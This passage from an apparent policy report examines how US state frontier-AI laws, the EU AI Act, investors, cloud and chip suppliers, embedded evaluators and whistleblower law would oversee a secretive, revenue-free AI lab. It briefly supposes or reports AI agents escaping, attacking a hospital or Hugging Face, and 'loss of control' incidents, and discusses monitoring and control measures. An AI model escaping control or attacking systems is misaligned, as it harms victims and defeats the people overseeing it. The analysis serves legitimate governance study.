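The example lab could count as a large developer without selling anything if it had a rich affiliate. SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. New York's *S. 8828* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition.

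SB 53 does not define "control." California's corporations law generally defines it as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether or not anyone uses that power. A court interpreting SB 53 would probably start from a similar definition.

Suppose a cloud company with $100 billion in revenue owns 30 per cent of the lab's voting shares and appoints one of its seven directors. The founders hold most of the other votes and can outvote the cloud company, so it is probably not an affiliate. It might be one if its contract let it choose the lab's chief executive or approve the research budget. A right to block a sale of the lab would be weaker evidence of control, because minority investors often have such rights to protect their money.

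Sharing an owner with another company could matter more. If one founder controlled both the lab and a software company with $600 million in revenue, the lab would count as a large frontier developer even if the two companies never dealt with each other. A venture capital fund that controlled the lab could have the same effect through other companies it controls. But most funds buy minority stakes, and a lab that wanted to avoid the heavier duties could keep rich investors from gaining control.

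### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law has the same two tiers as California's and much of the same text.

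The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If the example lab has all its staff and computers in California, the law does not cover it. If one researcher runs the model from an apartment in Brooklyn, the state could argue that the model operates partly in New York.

The lab would then have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The period starts once the lab has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so delaying a formal conclusion would not extend the deadline. The ban on false statements would also apply. But only large developers face the attorney general's penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

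New York also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they register by filing a disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. A private company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, and the state will publish the names of the developers that have filed. But the register covers only large developers, and officials probably know about those already.

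The new state office that runs the system, part of the Department of Financial Services, can consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, and the text does not limit these to large developers. The office might therefore be able to ask the example lab for more information without a new law, although the penalties would still apply only to large developers.

Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in May 2026 by 110 votes to none in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours according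 to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. They apply to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. The auditor reports on whether the company substantially complied with the law's requirements for its framework.

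The auditors would therefore mainly check whether a company had followed a plan it wrote itself. They could still discover that a lab had skipped its own tests, which no outsider could now discover at the example lab. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reports that lawmakers clarified what qualifications the auditors need and how company secrets are protected after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

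Because the revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, the heavier duties would also start late. If the example lab released its model in January 2028 and earned $2 billion that year, it would first count as a large developer in January 2029. Its first Illinois audit would not have to begin until about April.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

Two other California bills concern the private bodies that check AI developers' work. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The example lab might want that protection in case its agent attacked a hospital, but it could also choose not to apply.

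AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on their independence. Those duties fell on the auditor, so they would have affected the example lab only if it had hired one. Amendments in 2026 may have changed the details of both bills. The bills would apply directly to the lab only if they required even developers with no customers or revenue to seek certification or an audit.

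### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act grew out of European product safety law, which mostly regulates goods when a company supplies them to others. In the Act, "placing on the market" means making an AI system or general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. The company does not have to charge, so a free chatbot counts. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for its first use, either to someone else or for the company's own use in the EU.

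The Act distinguishes between a model and a system. The example lab's model is the trained network. If the lab adds software that lets its staff give the model coding tasks, the result is an AI system. The Act's definition of "putting into service" mentions systems but not models, which is one source of the dispute over internal use.

The Act also has two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service, although tests in real-world conditions do not qualify. The definition of a general-purpose model separately excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

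The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The example lab's training run far exceeded the threshold.

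The Commission expects providers to notify it early, sometimes before the model is finished, because they reserve computing power in advance. This makes sense for a company that plans to sell its model in Europe, but the example lab has no such plan. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market or puts a system into service, so on the usual reading the lab has no duty to notify.

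Those who favour a broader reading rely on the phrase "own use". If the lab opens an office in Dublin and its staff there start using the coding system, the lab has arguably put a system into service in the EU. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

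But the same recital exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A research lab with nothing to sell fits this exemption well. The lab could also claim the research exemptions, though its argument would be weaker if the Dublin staff used the model for hiring or accounting.

In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission gave internal use that falls outside this exemption as an example of placing a model on the market. On this view, a company that uses a model internally can come under the Act if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision on what the Act means.

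This makes the lab's first sale important in Europe even if it never releases the model. Suppose it sold a French drug company a list of promising molecules that its staff had found with the model. The drug company would never use the model, so California would not treat the sale as a deployment. But the model would be essential to a service for a European customer, and the Commission could argue that its rules applied.

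An accident would be a weaker basis for applying the EU AI Act. If the lab's agent broke into a hospital in Lyon, the break-in would affect patients' rights, but an attack is hard to describe as supplying a model in the course of business. If the Act did apply, the Commission could fine the lab up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the lab has no turnover, the maximum would be €15 million, roughly 0.3 per cent of the money it has raised.

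### The example lab under each law

The table assumes that the lab is in California and has some connection to New York and Illinois. Its answers are for December 2026.

| Law | Trigger | Duty | Does it bind the example lab today? | Fact that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents; make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes, but the law's penalties do not apply | $500 million in revenue would add penalties |
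| SB 53 | Release to a third party | Transparency report | No | First release |
| SB 53 | $500 million in revenue | Framework; summaries of risk from internal use | No | $500 million in revenue |
| RAISE Act | Training above 10^26 operations | 72-hour incident reports; no false statements | No, but it will from 1 January 2027, without penalties | $500 million in revenue would add penalties |
| RAISE Act | $500 million in revenue | Framework; disclosure statement; summaries of risk from internal use | No | $500 million in revenue, from 2027 |
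| Illinois SB 315 | Training above 10^26 operations | Incident reports | No, but it will from 1 January 2027 | None needed |
| Illinois SB 315 | $500 million in revenue | Framework; annual audit from 2028 | No | $500 million in revenue |
| SB 813 (2025 version) | A developer's application | Meet the certifier's standards | No | A decision to apply |
| AB 1405 (2025 version) | Work as an AI auditor | Enrolment and rules on independence | No | None, because the duties fall on the auditor |
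| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | Notification, risk assessment and incident reports | Probably not | First release in the EU, or perhaps a first sale there |

### Why lawmakers chose revenue and release

California and New York both started with proposals that had no revenue test. California's first attempt, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The example lab spent about $420 million on its run, so it would have been covered. Developers' duties would have begun before training and included having a way to shut the model down. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings.

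In early July 2025, SB 53 still applied in full to anyone who trained a model above 10^26 operations, so the example lab would have had to publish its assessments of risks from internal use. The revenue test came later that month. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, explains that the bill's author agreed to a threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Anthropic had recently suggested the same figure in its own proposal.

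By September, lawmakers had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. In a second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. Lawmakers also dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made the reports on internal use confidential, and excluded some incidents that caused only financial loss. In return, developers below the threshold kept a few basic duties.

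The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). That would have included the example lab. The final law instead adopted California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the final law's weaker requirements to pressure from the technology industry.

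Lawmakers seem to have chosen release as a trigger because companies already published safety documents when they launched a product. The California committee noted that these documents varied widely in detail, and the bill was meant to make them more consistent. A lab without products had no such practice to standardise. The committee recognised that the most serious risks might appear well before release, so the bill also required reports on internal use. But lawmakers then limited those reports to companies with high revenue.

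Legislators probably had companies with famous products in mind. *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, from the Illinois Senate Democrats, describes the law's main targets as developers of models such as ChatGPT and Claude. SB 53's findings also express a wish to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". The example lab is small by revenue and staff, but it may not be behind the frontier.

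In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic defended the exemption by arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens. This is a good reason to spare most start-ups. A company with 15 staff might struggle to pay for lawyers and auditors, and a law that only large firms could afford to follow would protect those firms from competition. Revenue is also easy to measure, since companies already calculate it for their accounts and taxes.

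The argument is much weaker for a company with $5 billion. If the example lab paid two people $500,000 a year each to write a framework and the summaries of internal risk, it would spend $1 million a year, or 0.02 per cent of the money it has raised. A test based on spending, as in New York's original bill, would exempt the company with 15 staff and still cover this lab.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups criticised SB 53 at the time, arguing that it should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek, a comparatively small Chinese company that had built a powerful model. The trade groups represented large companies that would have to comply, so they had reason to complain about exemptions for others. But the expert group that Newsom appointed after his veto had given the same warning. It added that a revenue test could catch big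 companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, partly so that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" developers. The example lab is plainly well-resourced, so the department could suggest a test based on capital or spending, though only the legislature could adopt it.

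### Federal moves to override state laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. It asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would replace conflicting state rules.

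An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override a state law, and a court can strike it down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. As of December 2026, neither Congress nor a court appears to have done this to the laws in California, New York or Illinois. The order did not stop New York from completing its law in March 2026 or Illinois from passing one in May.

Both California and New York would let a developer meet their incident reporting rules by following an equally strict federal rule that the state has approved. A federal standard could therefore replace part of these laws without a court case. The effect on the example lab would depend on what triggered the federal duty to report. If Congress overrode the state laws and required reports only from companies with large revenues, the lab would no longer have to report even a death, as it must now.

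## Whether investors, suppliers, evaluators and staff can replace the customer

The example lab has no customer and faces few penalties under the state laws that cover it, but it still depends on other people. Investors pay for its work, a cloud company or chip seller provides its computers, and 80 employees do the research. It could also invite outside evaluators. Any of these parties might learn what the lab does, judge it or stop it. Unlike a government sponsor, they don't answer to Congress, so it also matters whether they have any duty to the public.

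### What investors can demand

Investors in start-ups usually negotiate a right to information. Under a model agreement from the National Venture Capital Association, an American trade body, large shareholders receive regular accounts and can visit the company and question its managers. But the company may withhold anything it reasonably considers a trade secret. At the example lab, that exception would cover the training method and might cover the safety tests.

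A board seat gives an investor better access. Delaware, where most large start-ups register, lets directors inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to their role. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, but these duties can include watching for danger to the public. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015, the Delaware Supreme Court held in Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) that a shareholder could sue the directors for allegedly making no effort to monitor food safety. Damages in such a case go to the company, not to the victims. The duty to monitor would also be weaker at an AI lab, because courts apply it mainly to compliance with the law, and few laws govern the safety of AI research.

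A lab can become a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic has. Its directors must then balance profit against the interests of the people the company affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders can enforce this duty, and in a private company those who sue must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares.

Investors come closest to having a customer's leverage when they pay in stages. In a 1995 study of 794 venture-backed companies, the economist Paul Gompers found that investors monitored research-intensive companies more often and funded them for shorter periods at a time. If the example lab received its $5 billion in ten equal payments, its investors could refuse the next $500 million after a serious accident. A lab that received everything at once, had $4 billion left and spent $1 billion a year would need no more money from them for four years.

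Investors may also use their leverage for purposes other than oversight. Globes reported in August 2026 that some of SSI's investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. Such pressure could still help outsiders, because releasing a product would bring the lab under rules that do not apply to secret work.

Founder control weakens the investors' position further. Suppose the founders own 20 per cent of the shares, and each of their shares carries ten votes while every other share carries one. They then hold 71 per cent of the votes and can choose most of the directors. If a director appointed by an investor learned that an agent had escaped, he or she could object, but the other directors could outvote the objection, and the investor's director would normally have to keep the matter confidential. Investors often negotiate vetoes over a sale of the company or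 a new issue of shares, but seldom over research. Press reports in 2025 described an even stronger form of founder control at Thinking Machines Lab, where Murati's vote on the board outweighs those of all the other directors combined.

### Nvidia's agreement with SSI

Nvidia both supplies SSI and invests in it. In a joint announcement on 27 July 2026, the companies said that access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next computing platform, would increase SSI's computing power by an order of magnitude. SSI plans to reach that level within twelve months, according to it-daily. A Reuters report published by CNA, *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says*, cites one person briefed on the deal for the $5 billion figure, which is unconfirmed, and says the companies reached their agreement within weeks.

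Nvidia invested in SSI after getting what the companies called "rare access" to the lab's closely guarded research. SSI had no customers, but it opened its work to an outsider because it wanted something the outsider had. Nvidia's engineers could presumably judge whether the research justified ten times as much computing. But the companies did not mention a safety review or any right for Nvidia to keep examining the research or tell anyone what it found.

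Nvidia also has a conflict of interest. Globes expects SSI to repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. If Nvidia cut SSI off after an accident, it would lose those sales and reduce the value of its own shares in the lab. Nvidia has also invested in Thinking Machines Lab, which will deploy at least one gigawatt of its Vera Rubin systems, according to Nvidia. Alphabet also backs SSI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), and in 2025 its subsidiary Google agreed to supply SSI with its own AI chips. SSI could turn to Google if Nvidia withheld chips, but Google has the same conflict.

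### What a cloud company can see and cut off

Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues studied oversight through computing providers in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argue that a cloud company can estimate how much computing a project uses, and whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one, without reading the customer's code or data. Billing records show how many chips the customer used and for how long. Large training runs also tend to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, while the load on a finished model varies with demand.

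Suppose one cloud company rented the example lab 87,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second. The company could calculate that the lab had used no more than 7.5×10^26 operations. It could not tell from the bill alone that the lab's model took 3×10^26, because chips rarely work at their maximum speed and the lab might have trained several smaller models. It also could not tell from the bill what the model can do. The company might learn of an escaped agent only if a victim traced the agent's attack to the company's servers.

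In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it did not read the customer's data, but it found support for parts of the report in its own business records. On 25 September it disabled some of the services the unit used. Microsoft acted within two months, but it needed journalists to tell it where to look, and *The Guardian* reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

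A cloud company could interrupt the example lab's training immediately by cutting it off. But running a finished model for 80 people takes far fewer chips than training one, so a lab with its own copy could soon rent enough elsewhere. A chip seller has less power over chips the lab already owns. It can refuse new orders and technical support, but Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, which inspectors could use to check how a lab had trained it. This would require the chipmakers' cooperation and some way to make the lab admit the inspectors.

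Cloud companies have no general duty to report a domestic customer's training run, and privacy law may even forbid it. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prevents companies that store or process data for the public from volunteering customers' records to the government, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their large training runs, but the rule would not have covered the example lab, which is American.

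### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Investors and suppliers may know little about AI safety, but specialist evaluators understand it. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Amodei later proposed this access for the whole industry. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests shortly before a release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. The example lab plans no release, so it would never reach the stage of pre-release testing.

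Anthropic has given outside evaluators the broader access so far. By 15 October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question, but it cannot veto METR's findings. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, has less freedom because it needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

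Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes holding no equity in the developer among its criteria for independence. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and computing resources, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic's first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is less clearly independent. Anthropic will pay for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

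OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors on 16 November. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce may publish what it requested and whether OpenAI granted it.

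An AI safety researcher complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. The program still improves on the arrangement in June, when METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish an evaluation of one model.

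Evaluators also need time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but this admission comes from the investigators' own report.

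### What the example lab would gain from evaluators

OpenAI brings in outsiders to check its safety claims, find blind spots, and increase transparency and trust, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The example lab makes no public claims and has no users to reassure, so it would benefit mainly from finding its blind spots. That could be valuable to a team of 80 who may share the same assumptions. A good assessment might also persuade investors to make the next payment, or help the lab defend itself against a claim of negligence.

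But six evaluators would increase the number of people inside the lab by 7.5 per cent, and each evaluator might leak its methods. Their reports could also become evidence against the lab, so it might not want outsiders to record any accidents it has kept secret. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

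If the example lab copied Transluce's terms with OpenAI, the public would learn almost nothing, because Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The example lab uses all of its models only internally. Transluce gives its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a better precedent. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR published conclusions about the risks of using AI agents inside the companies.

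No evaluator in these programs can order a company to stop. Evaluators can publish a warning if their contract allows it, but the example lab has no customers who might leave after reading it. The lab can also refuse to admit evaluators.

### Legal protection for staff

Employees are the people most likely to know about an accident at a secret lab. California's SB 53 protects those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, a frontier developer may not punish them for reporting it or use a contract to prevent the report. To be protected, they must report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

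If a dismissed employee shows that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, but the example lab does not have to.

If five of the lab's staff assess such risks, this protection does not cover the other 75. California's general whistleblower law protects them when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, but dangerous AI research may not break any law. SB 53 also does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

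A dispute at OpenAI shows why conversations with evaluators matter. In October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling confidential information, according to Infobae's *Una startup de IA que ni cumple un mes alcanzó una valuación* (2026). Wang says OpenAI fired her for accidentally opening an executive's email. Korbak and Balesni think OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a republished CNBC article. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak". OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence does not settle who is right.

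The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would cover employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could file retaliation complaints with the Department of Labor, and go to court if it did not decide within 180 days. Employers could not make them give up these rights in a contract. The bill has no revenue test, so it would apply to the example lab. As of December 2026 Congress does not appear to have passed it, so it will probably lapse when the current Congress ends.

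The law already limits confidentiality agreements. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct reports of possible securities violations. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid a $225,000 penalty because its severance agreements made departing staff give up any reward for such reports. Neither the act nor the SEC rules protect an engineer who reveals a dangerous but legal experiment.

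### Large shareholdings in a small team

Staff at the example lab may also stay silent because they own part of it. If the lab is worth $20 billion and its staff hold 10 per cent, the average employee has shares worth $25 million and would lose $12.5 million on paper if a report halved the lab's value. SB 53 offers no reward to offset that loss, whereas a defence contractor's employee who reports a fraud can receive a share of what the government recovers. In a small team, managers may also guess who reported an accident, especially if only four people saw the logs.

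Research on accounting fraud supports this concern. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (2016) found that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their finances, and that those granting more options were less likely to face a whistleblower. Rewards for whistleblowing seem to encourage it. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 41 per cent of those in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of recovered government money, and 14 per cent of those elsewhere. Both studies concern financial misconduct at listed companies, so they are only indirect evidence about a private AI lab.

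Some AI researchers have spoken up despite the cost. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After *Vox* reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, and has since pledged to donate his equity, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Shares can also give staff a reason to prevent an accident that would ruin the company, but staff can do this by warning a manager without telling anyone outside.

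Staff can compel a lab if enough of them act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he was not consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter. Many employees were loyal to Altman, but his removal also put at risk a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The example lab would find it even harder to replace most of its 80 researchers, so a similar threat could stop its work.
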